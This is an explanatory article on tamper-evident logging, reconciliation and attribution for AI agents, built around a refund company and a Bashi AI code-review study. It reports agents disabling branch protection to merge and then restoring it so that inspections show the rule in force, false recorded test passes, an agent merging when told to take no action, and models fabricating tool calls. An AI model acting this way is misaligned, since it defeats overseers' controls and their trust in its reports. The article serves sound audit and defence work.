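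Records of commands run on the agent's machine are harder to protect. Many system recorders put each event in a queue and write it to disk a moment later. An attacker who gains administrator rights can change the queue before the record of the break-in reaches the disk. Zhao and colleagues' Nitro uses eBPF, the Linux facility that AgentSight also uses, to tag each event inside the kernel as it happens and immediately replace the key used for the tag. The attacker can still damage the entry but can't hide the damage from a verifier on another machine.

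Speed also matters because a recorder that falls behind loses entries. In Zhao and colleagues' tests under heavy load, existing systems lost between 31% and 98% of their entries, while Nitro lost almost none. An agent that starts thousands of harmless processes could make a slow recorder drop the entry for a harmful one.

NovaFabric prioritises the agent's speed over the safety of its records. Its recorder must never stall the agent, so it saves events in a local file, and a separate process signs and uploads them later. If the file fills up, the recorder drops or summarises events under a stated policy. When 314 machines uploaded their records at once, the slowest 1% of requests took about 27 seconds or longer. During that time, an agent with control of its machine could tamper with the unsigned file.

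Schneier and Kelsey let the operator adjust the delay. If the operator expects attackers to take over a machine once a minute, the machine should send its entries at least that often. If a fast and reliable connection is always available, the machine should send each entry as soon as it writes it, and the operator hardly needs evolving keys. The refund company's agent can't issue refunds without a connection anyway, so sending entries immediately is the natural choice. The company could let a spreadsheet search continue when recording falls behind, as long as the recorder reports how many entries it dropped.

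### Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, combine most of these methods in one system and measure the cost. Their recorder intercepts each tool call and writes an event with eight parts:

- the action the model proposed
- the rules that checked it
- any human approval
- the command that ran
- its effects
- the sources the agent had read
- the versions of the software involved
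- the agent that delegated the task, if there was one

The model's reasoning is deliberately left out, partly because providers may forbid logging it.

The recorder chains the events and groups them into batches, usually of 100. Each batch t gets a tree with top fingerprint M_t, and the batches form a second chain:

R_t = H(M_t ‖ R_{t−1}).

The system publishes R_t on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain. If someone deletes a whole batch, the next batch won't connect to anything. The events' full contents are encrypted and stored off the blockchain.

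The median time to record an event was 47.6 microseconds, compared with 20.3 for a plain log. Storage rose from 272 to 512 bytes per event. About one event in a hundred closed a batch, and preparing the blockchain transaction then took up to about 30 milliseconds. These figures come from artificial workloads on one laptop-class machine, plus a check on 38 events from real coding runs. The overhead is still tiny compared with the time a payment takes.

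Bindschaedler and colleagues then tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The chain alone exposed nine of the ten edits. It missed the edit to the last event because there was no later event to check it against. Adding trees exposed all ten. The researchers can't have rebuilt the chain after these edits, because the chain alone would then have exposed none of them. The last event was also already in a finished batch, since 10,000 events divide exactly into batches of 100. In everyday use, the latest events usually wouldn't be. Adding the published fingerprints raised detection of forks, in which an operator keeps two versions of the log, from none to all ten.

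The cost depends on how often the system publishes. These are Bindschaedler and colleagues' estimates for 100,000 events at one event per second. The researchers measured how much processing each transaction needed on Base Sepolia, a test network. They then applied assumed prices for Ethereum, a large public blockchain, and for a cheaper network that settles on it:

| Events per batch | Time before publication | Cost on Ethereum itself | Cost on a cheaper network that settles on Ethereum |
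| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

At these prices, a checkpoint every 10 minutes would cost the refund company about 33 cents a day on the cheaper network and almost $1,000 a day on Ethereum. The company should publish checkpoints at fixed time intervals rather than after a set number of events, because at 200 refunds a day, a batch of 100 would take half a day to fill.

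Protecting the stored record may not require a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain with write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. For two parties who can agree on an intermediary, they suggest a timestamping service, which signs a fingerprint of the log together with the time. They recommend a public blockchain for disputes between organisations that have no intermediary they both trust. An operator could still delay publishing a fingerprint, so somebody has to watch for late ones. If the operator loses the log, the published fingerprint proves that it existed but can't restore it.

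The system explicitly does not aim to ensure that the record is complete. If an action bypasses the recorder, or someone suppresses an event before its batch closes, every fingerprint still matches. The recorder also sits in the path of the agent's tool calls. If it runs under the harness's account, its output is still an agent log, though one well protected against later edits.

### Secrets in a permanent record

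A record that nobody can delete also keeps data that the company would want to remove, such as passwords. *Soei* (2026) examined five months of one developer's logs from coding agents and found strings resembling passwords or keys in 1,326 records, spread over 16 of 45 sessions. Only 44 of these records were messages from people. Another 654 were the agents' own messages and 628 were arguments to tools, because agents repeated secrets and passed them into commands. The matches included five distinct access tokens that the researchers identified with high confidence.

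For the refund company, this is a security problem as well as a privacy problem. Under the permission table, the log reader can't issue refunds. But if the agent ever prints a working refund key and the recorder saves it, anyone who can read the log can use the key to issue refunds. P\*(log reader) then includes an action that P(log reader) doesn't. The company can't remove the entry under a compliance lock, so its only remedy is to cancel the key.

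The recorder should therefore remove secrets before it stores an entry. Soei does this, and its filtered log had no matches for the same kinds of strings, though a filter can only catch the patterns it covers. NovaFabric's filter removed all 14 types of credential its developer planted and left nine harmless lookalikes unchanged. It also keeps a signed list of what it removed and where. Seyedkazemi Ardebili notes that this list doesn't prove that no secret remains, since a key in an unfamiliar format would pass through the filter and end up inside a validly signed record.

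Filtering also gives the recorder a legitimate reason to change data before storing it, which an attacker could exploit to hide the amount of a refund. The company should filter only free text, such as commands and messages, and record order numbers and amounts unchanged.

### Who may read the record, and for how long

An investigator looking into order 5512 doesn't need to read other customers' records. In Schneier and Kelsey's design, the key that encrypts each entry depends on the entry's type. The trusted verifier gives a reader keys only for the entries that reader is allowed to see. The reader can't use these keys to forge entries, because nobody can derive the authentication key from them.

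Agent Flight Recorder also encrypts each event under its own key. It starts from one master secret, derives a key K_t for each batch, and from that derives a key for each event:

K_t = HKDF(master, t) and k_{t,i} = HKDF(K_t, i).

HKDF is a standard one-way method for deriving keys. An auditor who needs three events out of a thousand gets three keys and can't compute the others. But anyone who obtains K_t, for example through a court order, can read the whole batch.

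The company should set a separate retention period for each kind of entry before it turns on a compliance lock. European data protection law bars companies from keeping personal data longer than necessary, while tax and accounting rules often require them to keep payment records for years. A single period will be too long for the customers' messages or too short for the payment records.

When a retention period ends, the log store has to delete old entries without letting anyone delete newer ones unnoticed. Crosby and Wallach's tree can include labels, such as an expiry date, in its fingerprints, so an auditor can verify that the store deleted only expired entries. A simpler method is to delete an entry's contents but keep its fingerprint, which leaves the chain intact.

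### Erasure by destroying a key

A customer may ask a company to erase their data before the retention period ends. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people this right in many situations, with exceptions for data that a company must keep by law or needs for a legal claim. An exception will often cover the amount and date of a refund, but it may not cover the customer's explanation of why they wanted it.

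If the log store can't delete the entry, the company can encrypt it from the start and later destroy the key. The entry and its fingerprint stay in place, so the company can still verify the chain, but nobody can read the contents.

Whether this works depends on how the company creates its keys. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that destroying a single event's key in their system achieves nothing, because anyone with the batch key can derive it again. They would destroy or replace the batch key instead. But under their formula, anyone with the master secret can regenerate the batch key, so they would have to destroy the master secret too. A separate random key for each customer would be simpler for the refund company, though the company would still have to destroy every copy of that key, including those in backups.

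Fingerprints can also reveal erased contents. If an entry says only "order 5512, 400 dollars", someone who guesses that text can fingerprint it and check for a match. Adding a long random value to each entry before encrypting it prevents this, because the random value becomes unreadable along with the rest of the entry.

The agent must have no control over these keys. This is easy to overlook because erasure requests arrive in the support inbox that the agent reads. A thief who tricked the agent into issuing a refund could then ask it to erase everything about the order. The company should send erasure requests to a person outside the support system, require a second approval, and check for open disputes before erasing anything. It should also keep a permanent record of which key was destroyed, when and why.

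Whether destroying a key counts as erasure under the GDPR is unsettled. *GDPR-Compliant Use of Blockchain for Secure Usage Logs* (2021) calls the approach flawed because encryption only makes data pseudonymous, so data protection duties still apply. The counterargument is that once every copy of the key is gone, nobody can connect the data to a person. The EU's highest court gave this some support in *EDPS v SRB* (2025), when it held that pseudonymised data isn't necessarily personal data for someone who has no reasonable means of identifying the people in it. But that case concerned data that one organisation had passed to another, not data whose key had been destroyed.

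The nearest official guidance concerns blockchains, which pose the same deletion problem as a locked storage bucket. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), made up of the EU's national regulators, adopted the final version of its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) on 7 July. PPC Land's *EDPB forces blockchain firms to avoid storing personal data on chain* describes them as unusually direct about the limits of encryption. But in *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain*, the law firm Slaughter and May regrets that they don't say more about when encryption or hashing makes data anonymous, particularly after the 2025 ruling. According to MLex's *Guidelines on anonymization, AI web scraping, blockchain adopted by EDPB* (2026), the board put its separate guidelines on anonymisation out for consultation at the same time, so those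 were not yet final.

According to Slaughter and May, the board says correcting personal data may sometimes require erasing it instead of adding a later entry. The bookkeeper's rule of never changing an old entry may therefore not always satisfy the law.

Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that key destruction is legally sufficient, and the refund company shouldn't rely on it where it has an alternative. It can keep customers' messages in ordinary encrypted storage, under an administrator who doesn't run the agent, and put only their fingerprints in the locked record. The company can then delete a message outright, and until it does, the fingerprint will show whether anyone has changed it.

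## Finding actions that were never recorded

Locks, hash chains and checkpoints protect only entries that have reached the log store, so they can't reveal a refund that no recorder captured. *HANSARD*, a proposed design for investigating harm caused by AI agents, states that tamper-evident logging proves that entries haven't been altered, but never that the log is complete (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026).

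An auditor can find a refund that is missing from the log only by comparing the log with another record of the same refunds, unless someone arranged in advance for a missing entry to leave a visible gap.

### Two histories with the same records

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* proves that an agent's own log can never establish that all of its actions followed a policy. Suppose the refund company claims that a manager approved every refund above 300 dollars in March before the money moved. An auditor can reach one of three verdicts: the records support the claim, they contradict it, or they leave it undecidable. The proof rests on a few assumptions:

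- The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own records and may sign them. It can leave out an action, but it never records one that it did not take.
- An independent writer, such as a gateway run by another team, accurately records whatever passes through it. The audited party can't alter that record.
- If an independent writer records an approval from someone's signed-in account, the owner of the account gave it.

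Now imagine two histories of March. In h₁, the agent issued two refunds above 300 dollars, a manager approved both, and the agent logged both. In h₂, the agent issued the same two refunds and also paid 400 dollars on order 5512 without approval, but left that refund out of its log. Write R(h) for the records that the auditor reads in history h. If the auditor reads only the agent log, then

R(h₁) = R(h₂), although the claim is true in h₁ and false in h₂.

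An auditor has to give the same verdict on identical records. "Supported" would be wrong in h₂ and "contradicted" would be wrong in h₁, so to avoid ever being wrong, the auditor must answer "undecidable". This holds however many compliant refunds the log contains, because there is always a second possible history with one more refund that the agent didn't record.

Signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints can't reveal an unrecorded action, because they are the same whether the agent acted without recording it or didn't act at all. Likewise, if only the agent records that a manager approved a refund, the records could be identical even if no manager did.

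One authenticated record of a refund that broke the policy is enough to disprove the claim that the agent followed it. But if the violation is that something is missing, such as an approval, the auditor also needs to know that the record of approvals is complete. A rule against any refund above 300 dollars would be easier to enforce, since a single entry for a 400-dollar refund would prove a violation.

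The assumption that agents never invent entries is generous, since OpenAI's agents put false tool calls into their transcripts in July 2026. Dropping it adds possible histories, so the agent log still can't support the claim. It also weakens any contradiction that relies on the agent's own entry, because the agent might have recorded a violation that never happened. The assumption that the gateway records accurately matters more in practice, because even an independent gateway can lose entries.

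### The March emails

The paper illustrates the argument with an invented firm whose agent summarises documents and emails them. The firm says that a person approves every external email. This claim is too vague to check, so the paper narrows it to emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026. Each email must be covered by a grant, a signed permission that names the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint. A signed-in person must have approved the grant before the agent sent the email.

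At first the auditor has only the agent's settings, which include an approval step and let the agent email any address. The settings don't show what the agent sent in March, so the auditor can't confirm or refute the claim. The auditor then gets three logs: the agent's own, the authorisation server's log of grants, and the mail gateway's log of deliveries.

| Email | Evidence | Finding |
| --- | --- | --- |
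| tx-19 | The server logged a person's approval at 10:02:11, and the gateway logged delivery at 10:02:15. All three logs agree on the recipient and attachment. | Complied |
| tx-23 | The agent log has a confirmation from its chat window. The gateway delivered the email, but the server has no grant for it. | Violation, if the server's log is complete |
| tx-31 | The agent log names no grant, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage. | Undecidable |
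| A fourth email | The gateway lists four emails from the agent's account. The agent log lists three, and its signatures and hash chain are valid. | Undecidable |

Email tx-23 is enough by itself to contradict the claim about March. The agent's interface wrote the confirmation, so the confirmation proves only that somebody using that account clicked a button. The user may well have wanted to send the email, but the policy required a grant.

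The auditor should not report tx-31 as a violation, because the grant may have been in the lost log. The auditor should report the loss as a separate record-keeping failure. The fourth email has at least three possible explanations: the agent sent it outside its logged path, the log dropped the entry, or a person used the same account. If the gateway had recorded which program sent each email, the auditor could tell these explanations apart.

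Even without tx-23, the claim would lack support until the auditor had matched every March delivery to a grant. The case is a teaching example, and nobody has yet measured how reliably auditors reach the right verdicts with this method.

### Comparing the gateway's log with the agent log

The refund company can test its own logs by reconciliation:

1. Choose a period and wait until late entries have arrived.
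2. Fetch each log directly from where it is stored, and check its hash chain and checkpoints if it has them.
3. Pair the entries by request identifier, using each entry only once.
4. Compare the order number, amount and outcome within each pair.
5. List every unpaired entry in either log, and every pair whose details differ.
6. Look up each item on the list in a third record, and write down its cause or that the cause is unknown.

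Suppose that over six days the gateway's log has 1,204 refunds and the agent log has 1,201. The company finds 1,199 pairs that agree in every detail and none that disagree. That leaves

1,204 − 1,199 = 5 refunds only in the gateway's log, and
1,201 − 1,199 = 2 refunds only in the agent log.

Comparing totals would suggest three problems when there are seven. If the agent log had three more false entries, the totals would match. A program can compare all 1,204 refunds in moments, so the company doesn't need to sample them.

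Financial auditors use the term "test of completeness" for a search for refunds missing from the agent log, and "test of occurrence" for a search for logged refunds that may never have happened.

Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, gives a formal version for agents that change files. Let D be the changes that an observer finds by comparing the files before and after a run, and S the actions that the log lists as approved and successfully carried out. The log passes if

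D = S,

where D and S both list pairs of an operation and its target, and repeated pairs count separately. Counting repeats matters for refunds, because two payments on order 5512 shouldn't match a single entry.

Metere tested the comparison in 27,000 simulated runs. In four-fifths of them, a program planted one of four faults: an action that bypassed approval, a log entry for an action that never happened, an approved action that silently failed, or an action on the wrong target. The comparison caught every fault and raised no false alarms. This confirms its logic, but the test program had a perfect view of every file, and a company's second record will rarely be that good.

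Metere's comparison also ignores content, so a refund of 400 dollars would match an entry for 40 dollars on the same order. Step 4 of the procedure catches this, but only if both logs contain the amount. *Auditable Agents* (2026) measures the share of actions that appear in a log separately from whether each entry has enough detail to reconstruct what happened. A log with 1,204 entries that each read "refund issued" could score perfectly on the first measure but would score very poorly on the second. According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, a September 2026 draft on agent identity from the IETF, an internet standards body, requires logs to include the requested action but doesn't require details such as its recipient.

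Without a shared identifier, the company would have to match refunds by order, amount and time, and two partial refunds of 25 dollars on one order would be hard to tell apart. The harness should create the identifier and log it before sending the request, so that a crash doesn't leave an entry without one. The gateway then copies the identifier into its own entry and passes it to the payment service. The gateway must reject any identifier it has already received, because otherwise the agent could send two refunds under one identifier and the second would look like a duplicate entry for the first.

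### Explaining the seven unmatched refunds

The company should first check whether any two of the seven are the same refund, because if somebody changed a refund's identifier in the agent log, that refund would appear once in each group. It should then look up all seven in the payment service's record to find out which moved money.

These are the likeliest explanations for the five refunds that only the gateway logged:

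| Explanation | Innocent or serious | Record that would decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The harness wrote its entry just after the period ended | Innocent | The next day's agent log |
| The virtual machine restarted before the harness saved the entry | Innocent | The host's record of restarts |
| Two processes wrote at once and the agent log lost a line | Innocent | Damaged lines in the agent log, and another refund at the same moment in the gateway's log |
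| An employee issued the refund through the agent's account | Either | The gateway's record of the network address and signing key, and the employee's sign-in record |
| The agent deleted the entry | Serious | The host's record of commands, or an earlier copy of the agent log |
| The agent wrote a script that sent the request without using the refund tool | Serious | The host's record of processes |
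| Somebody copied the agent's signing key to another machine | Serious | The network address in the gateway's log |

The two refunds that appear only in the agent log have a different set of explanations:

| Explanation | Innocent or serious | Record that would decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The gateway refused the request, and the harness logged it as a refund anyway | Innocent | The gateway's entries for refused requests |
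| The harness logged one refund twice | Innocent | The request identifiers, and a single payment at the payment service |
| The model reported a refund without calling the tool | Innocent, but the customer has no money | The log of model traffic |
| The gateway passed on the request but lost its entry | Either | The payment service's record, and a gap in the gateway's numbering |
| The agent paid with another key and bypassed the gateway | Serious | The payment service's record, including the network address |
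| Somebody invented the entry to make a customer look repaid | Serious | The payment service's record, and the host's record of who changed the file |

Language models are known to report actions that never happened. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) counts a run as fabricated if the model's final answer claims an action or result from a tool when no tool returned anything. Such claims can end up in an agent log that includes the model's own account of its work.

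*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) offers a way to catch tool calls that a model invents. The harness, which the paper calls the agent runtime, signs a receipt with a unique identifier for each tool call. The model has no access to the signing key, so it can't produce a valid receipt for a call it never made. A subverted harness could still forge receipts, because it holds the key.

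Suppose the payment service paid all five refunds in the first group and neither in the second. Two of the five appear in the next day's agent log, and two coincide with a restart. The fifth is order 5512, and the host recorded a `sed` command on the log file nineteen minutes after the payment. The gateway refused one of the requests in the second group. It never received the other, and the log of model traffic contains no tool call for it, so a customer is still waiting for a refund that the model reported as sent. The company can investigate order 5512 as tampering, since the other six discrepancies have ordinary causes.

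Commands on the virtual machine are harder to reconcile because one tool call can start dozens of processes. The company could instead check that every process the host recorded descends from a tool call in the agent log. It will also have to allow for harmless differences. For example, Dai and colleagues found that the coding harness Cline saved long file reads only in shortened form.

### Actions missing from both logs

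If the agent issues a refund with an old key and logs nothing, only a second reconciliation, comparing the gateway's log with the payment service's record, will reveal it.

Even this comparison covers only payments through that service. Suppose the agent can also add store credit to a customer's account through the order system. Store credit is worth money, but it never passes through the gateway or the payment service, so the agent could give it away and both reconciliations could still find no discrepancies. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* accepts that no reconciliation can rule out an action that bypassed every recorded path.

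An operator can at least disclose which channels it records. In Sardianos and colleagues' design, the operator seals and publishes a list of the channels it will record and the ones it knows it won't before the system starts. An investigator can later distinguish evidence that nobody planned to collect from evidence that has gone missing. The refund company would list store credit as unrecorded, which might prompt someone to start recording it.

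### Sequence numbers and heartbeats

Reconciliation finds a missing entry hours or days later, but sequence numbers can reveal one within minutes on a busy day. If the gateway numbers each request and the log store receives 1,203, 1,204 and 1,206, entry 1,205 is missing. Sardianos and colleagues give each channel its own counter and raise an alarm as soon as the entry after the gap arrives.

Entries have to be numbered before they can get lost. If the log store numbered them on arrival, an entry lost on the way would never get a number, so it would leave no gap. A refund that bypasses the gateway also leaves no gap, because the gateway never numbers it. Sardianos and colleagues limit their guarantee to channels that pass through a recorder. They also accept that a dishonest recorder can't be stopped from inside its own organisation, only exposed when its records conflict with somebody else's.

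Sequence numbers don't reveal missing entries at the end of the log. If somebody deletes entry 1,206 when it is the newest, the remaining numbers are still consecutive. The numbers also show no gap if the recorder stops, because no later entry is written.

A heartbeat lets the company tell whether there were no refunds or the recorder failed to record them. Every minute, the recorder signs a short message containing the time and the highest entry number it has assigned. If the heartbeat at 14:05 contains 1,206 and the log store's newest entry is 1,204, two entries are missing or late. If no heartbeat arrives, the recorder or its connection has failed. When there are no refunds, the heartbeats continue with the same number.

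The part of the recorder that writes entries should supply the number in each heartbeat. Otherwise another part could keep sending heartbeats after the part that records refunds had crashed. The signature should also cover the time, so that nobody can replay yesterday's heartbeat to hide an outage.

### Entries lost to simultaneous writing

Jing's ledger recorded every step when actions ran one after another, but it silently lost 9.66% of its entries with two simultaneous writers and 31.32% with eight. With four writers it lost 21.93%. The test also left 12 torn (damaged or incomplete) lines. The program that read the ledger skipped malformed lines without a warning, so someone using it would not have known that anything was wrong.

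Jing fixed the loss with three changes. A lock lets only one process write at a time, each entry is written to the file in a single operation, and the process waits until the operating system has put the entry on disk. With these changes, the ledger lost no entries in five runs each with one, two, four and eight writers, but each write took about 4.5 times as long.

These rates come from processes that were made to write at the same time. A company with 200 refunds a day would seldom have two arrive together, so it should expect a much smaller loss. A recorder of commands is more likely to lose lines, because agents often run several commands in parallel. If the company runs several copies of a recorder, each copy should have its own counter, so that a lost line leaves a gap in the numbering. The program that reads the log should also report the number of damaged lines.

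### Stopping the agent when recording fails

When the recorder can't write, the operator can stop the agent or let it carry on without a record. Microsoft's *CREATE SERVER AUDIT* describes three settings for this in SQL Server, a widely used database:

- `CONTINUE` lets all operations proceed. The server does not keep the missing entries, though it goes on trying to record new ones.
- `FAIL_OPERATION` blocks any operation that would need an entry and allows the rest.
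- `SHUTDOWN` stops the whole server.

`CONTINUE` is the default, so the audit can have gaps even if the operator never chose to allow them. Microsoft recommends this setting when keeping the database running matters more than a complete audit. The server can also hold entries for up to a second before processing them, unless the operator chooses synchronous delivery.

Vault, HashiCorp's program for storing keys and passwords, is stricter. It writes its logs through components called audit devices and, according to HashiCorp's *Audit devices*, does not answer a request if none of them can record it. HashiCorp advises running several. If one fails outright, Vault continues as long as another can write. But if one hangs in the middle of a write, every request waits for it, so having a second device doesn't prevent all outages. An entry may also reach only some of the devices, so a reader has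 to combine their logs to get a complete one.

Vault's strict auditing also skips a few operations, including locking and unlocking Vault and replacing the keys that unlock it. Auditing doesn't start until an administrator turns it on. A refund company that kept its payment key in Vault would need to add these exceptions to its list of unrecorded actions.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) also requires an entry before an action can run, and concludes that every executed action has evidence. That holds for actions that pass through its checks, but a script with its own credential could still act without an entry.

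Whether the agent should stop or continue when its actions can't be recorded depends on what it is about to do. It should stop before actions that are hard to reverse, such as issuing refunds, deleting files or changing permissions, and before reading customers' payment details, because nobody can undo a leak. Delaying a 400-dollar refund by an hour is a smaller problem than making a payment with no record, which the company would struggle to trace. The agent can continue with low-risk work, such as the spreadsheet search, and with actions where delay would do more harm than a gap in the log. For example, an agent that can freeze orders that look fraudulent should still be able to do so during an outage.

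If the agent stops whenever recording fails, anyone who can break the recorder can halt refunds, but if the agent continues, that person can act without being recorded. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from the US standards agency NIST, describes a middle course. Its control for logging failures requires the system to alert named staff within a set time. A stricter version adds a full shutdown, a partial shutdown or a reduced mode of operation, unless a backup way of logging is available, which can record less than the main log.

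For the refund company, the backup could be a small store, run by a different administrator, that records only the request identifier, order number, amount and agent. While the main store is down, the gateway could let refunds below 50 dollars through once the backup has recorded them, and hold the rest. If both stores fail, the gateway should hold every refund. Some payments will already be in progress when recording stops, so once it resumes, the company should reconcile its records for that period with the payment service's before releasing the held refunds.

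## When agents act through people's accounts

A refund can appear in every log with the right amount and an intact hash chain but still be attributed to the wrong actor. Suppose the refund company requires a manager's approval for any refund above 300 dollars. One manager lets an assistant agent on her computer work through her long approval queue while signed in as her. The agent approves a 400-dollar refund on order 5512. The gateway correctly records the order, the amount, the time and the manager's account. Reconciliation finds nothing wrong, because the gateway and the payment service have matching records of the payment, and neither records whether the manager or the agent was using the account.

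Anderson's reference monitor relies on the system to identify every user correctly, which it doesn't do when an agent is signed in as a manager. At a London startup, 71 changes to the company's code went through in two weeks on approvals that an agent gave through a manager's account.

### Code review at Bashi AI

Bashi AI builds software that helps credit funds assess borrowers. Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, examined how code reached its product between 21 July and 16 October 2026. Manji, the company's technical lead, directed most of the agents in the study and manages the other two engineers on the team. The study is therefore good evidence that this problem can occur, but it can't show how common the problem is elsewhere.

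Bashi AI keeps its code on GitHub. A programmer changes it by opening a pull request, a proposed change that others can comment on and approve. Merging the pull request adds the change to the shared code. Bashi AI was preparing for SOC 2, an audit of how a company protects its customers' data, and had to explain how each change reached the product. For production releases and for `main`, the branch that holds the current code, it required that an account other than the author's approve each pull request and that an automated test pass before the merge. GitHub's branch protection can block merges that break such rules.

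Manji ran many sessions of the coding agent Claude Code in parallel, each with its own instructions. Some wrote code, one reviewed pull requests and submitted approvals, and another ran the merges. No agent had its own GitHub account, so Manji's sessions used Manji's account and the engineers' sessions used theirs. Of the 786 pull requests merged during the study, Manji linked 657 (83.6%) to agents. An explicit marker identified 229 of these. The other 428 had no marker but came from Manji's account, where agents opened nearly all the pull requests.

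### Recomputing the rule from GitHub's records

Manji then checked every merge against the rule without assuming that branch protection had worked. For each pull request, the procedure took the last version before the merge and tested two conditions:

1. An account other than the author's approved exactly this version before the merge. The approval had to be that reviewer's latest verdict, and it didn't count if GitHub or anyone else had dismissed it.
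2. The most recent test run to start on this version before the merge also finished before the merge, and passed.

The exact version matters because an approval doesn't cover code that somebody adds afterward. The procedure retrieved every attempt at the test, so a rerun couldn't hide an earlier failure. It needed only about a thousand read-only requests to GitHub, so a company could run it regularly.

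These are the results, leaving out 63 pull requests from a bot that updates third-party software:

| Period | Merges | Valid approval | Passing test | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Setup, to 27 September | 391 | 105 | 379 | 103 |
| Transition, 28 September to 2 October | 59 | 41 | 55 | 41 |
| Enforced, from 3 October | 273 | 267 | 267 | 267 |
| Enforced, merges into `main` only | 263 | 263 | 263 | 263 |

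All 263 merges into `main` in the enforced period satisfied the rule. For 192 of them, the valid approval came from an engineer's account. For the other 71 (27%), it came only from Manji's account, and an agent had submitted all of those approvals. In 57 of the 71, the change also carried an agent's marker, which meant an agent had worked on it too, but in GitHub's record it looked as if one person had checked another's work.

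### What the session transcripts added

GitHub's records alone could not have shown this. Claude Code saves a transcript of each session on the machine where it runs, and Manji searched more than 2,000 of these transcripts for commands that approved or merged pull requests. Manji matched each command to an event that GitHub recorded within the next ten minutes, or within four hours for scripts that waited for tests. A hand check of 30 matches found one error.

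A comparison of GitHub's record with the agent logs showed that, from 28 September, Manji's account approved 86 of the engineers' pull requests, and an agent submitted all 86 approvals. The account also made 317 merges. Agents or their scripts made 310 of these, and Manji couldn't find the command for the other seven.

The transcripts showed who had submitted each approval but not who had made the decision. Manji made some of the decisions and had agents pass them on, but left others to agents with instructions to review the code critically, and kept no record of which were which. The 71 merges therefore don't prove that human judgment was absent, but nobody can now establish who decided any of them.

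Claude Code deletes transcripts after about 30 days, so the oldest that survived was from 14 September, nearly eight weeks into the study. Manji could still check the enforced period, but by late November routine deletion would have removed those transcripts too, unless somebody had copied them. An auditor arriving then would have found what looked like 71 ordinary approvals by the technical lead. Of the 71 approved changes, 43 had reached production by 16 October.

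The transcripts are also agent logs, so they would be weak evidence against an agent that wanted to hide an approval. They covered only Manji's machine, so Manji couldn't use them to check the engineers' approvals. One engineer reported using agents to read the code, run the tests and draft reviews, then checking their findings before deciding what to post. So the engineers' approvals on the 192 merges haven't been verified as human reviews either.

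### Agents that could switch the rule off

Manji's account could also change branch protection, so an agent using it could either satisfy the rule or suspend it. These agents had the permissions in the administrator's row of the permission table as well as those in their own.

At 12:59 on 25 September, one agent session extended the rule to administrators. At 14:03 another session lifted it again. That session and its helpers merged nine pull requests before restoring the rule at 16:19. On 29 September, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the setting ten seconds later. From 30 September, during a security emergency that the team had logged, scripts switched enforcement off before each merge and back on immediately afterwards. Anyone who inspected the settings between merges would have found the rule in force.

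In the transition period, 17 merges into `main` or production broke the rule. Thirteen received approval afterwards and four never did. On 1 October, while enforcement was off, the merge script read the wrong status and recorded four merges as passing their tests. Three had failed, and the fourth had no test run that started before the merge.

Manji had trouble reconstructing these changes because GitHub's settings page shows only the current rules, and the company's GitHub plan didn't include API access to the audit log. The history came from the transcripts and from a change log that agents had helped write, which also contained the four false passes. Agents made every change to branch protection that appears in the transcripts, but the transcripts would have missed any changes a person made on GitHub's website. An operator needs an independent record of both the actions a control governs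 and changes to the control itself.

Branch protection also covered only `main` and production. On 14 October, an agent merged seven pull requests into unprotected working branches in 58 seconds. Six of them had approvals only for earlier versions, and their tests started 8 to 11 minutes after the merges. This broke no rule, because an engineer approved the combined change and it passed its test before it reached `main`. But GitHub's history attributes the agent's seven merges to the technical lead.

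Written instructions did not reliably restrain the agents. On 19 August, an agent told to do research and take no action merged two pull requests. Manji learned of it from a routine query, not from the agent's report. Between 21 September and 8 October, the company wrote 45 standing corrections for its agents. Only three were backed by a technical mechanism and seven by a partial one. The other 35 relied on agents reading and following the text.

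### Separate identities and approvals that agents can't give

Each agent should have its own identity, so that the record names the agent when it acts. On GitHub this isn't enough, because an identity that can open pull requests can also submit reviews. Manji therefore recommends listing only people in GitHub's code-owners file and requiring a code owner's approval for every merge. Agents could still comment on code, but their approvals wouldn't count, and only people could change branch protection. The code-owners file is in the repository that agents edit, so a person must also approve any changes to it.

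Agents must also have no access to people's credentials. If the refund company gives its assistant agent a new account but leaves the manager signed in on the same machine, the agent can still approve refunds as her, so the new account reduces the agent's P but not its P\*.

The manager could instead approve refunds on her phone, which the agent can't use. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, an IETF draft by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), describes such an arrangement. The agent requests access from an authorization server, which issues permissions. The server sends the request to the user's phone, where the user approves or refuses it. The draft forbids agents from treating a click in their own interface as sufficient authorization.

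The company also has to define what an approval means. The engineer at Bashi AI who used review agents approved two pull requests on the condition that someone fix a particular problem. GitHub recorded both as ordinary approvals, and both went through Manji's account without the fix. Likewise, if the manager will pay 400 dollars only once the goods come back, she should withhold her approval until they do. Even a genuine approval is limited evidence. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* points out that records can't establish what the approver understood.

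Bashi AI has not tested these identity changes. Three days after the study period ended, its agents were still using Manji's account. Manji planned to give them their own identity before the audit, and to disclose the approvals that agents had submitted.

### What each entry should contain

An entry for a delegated action should identify the person, the agent, the session and the authority that the person gave. Here is the approval of order 5512 with a shared account and with separate identities, using invented identifiers:

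| Field | Shared account | Separate identities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent that requested the refund | refund-agent | refund-agent, session 9f2c |
| Agent that prepared the approval | Not recorded | assistant-agent, session 41d0 |
| Person who approved | manager-07 | manager-07, on her phone |
| Authority | Not recorded | Grant 118: one refund on order 5512, up to 400 dollars, valid until 15:00 |

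The session matters because one agent may run dozens of conversations at once. If a customer tricked the agent in one of them, the company needs to find that conversation without suspecting all the others. The grant matters because the manager authorized one payment. If the agent sends the refund twice, no grant covers the second payment.

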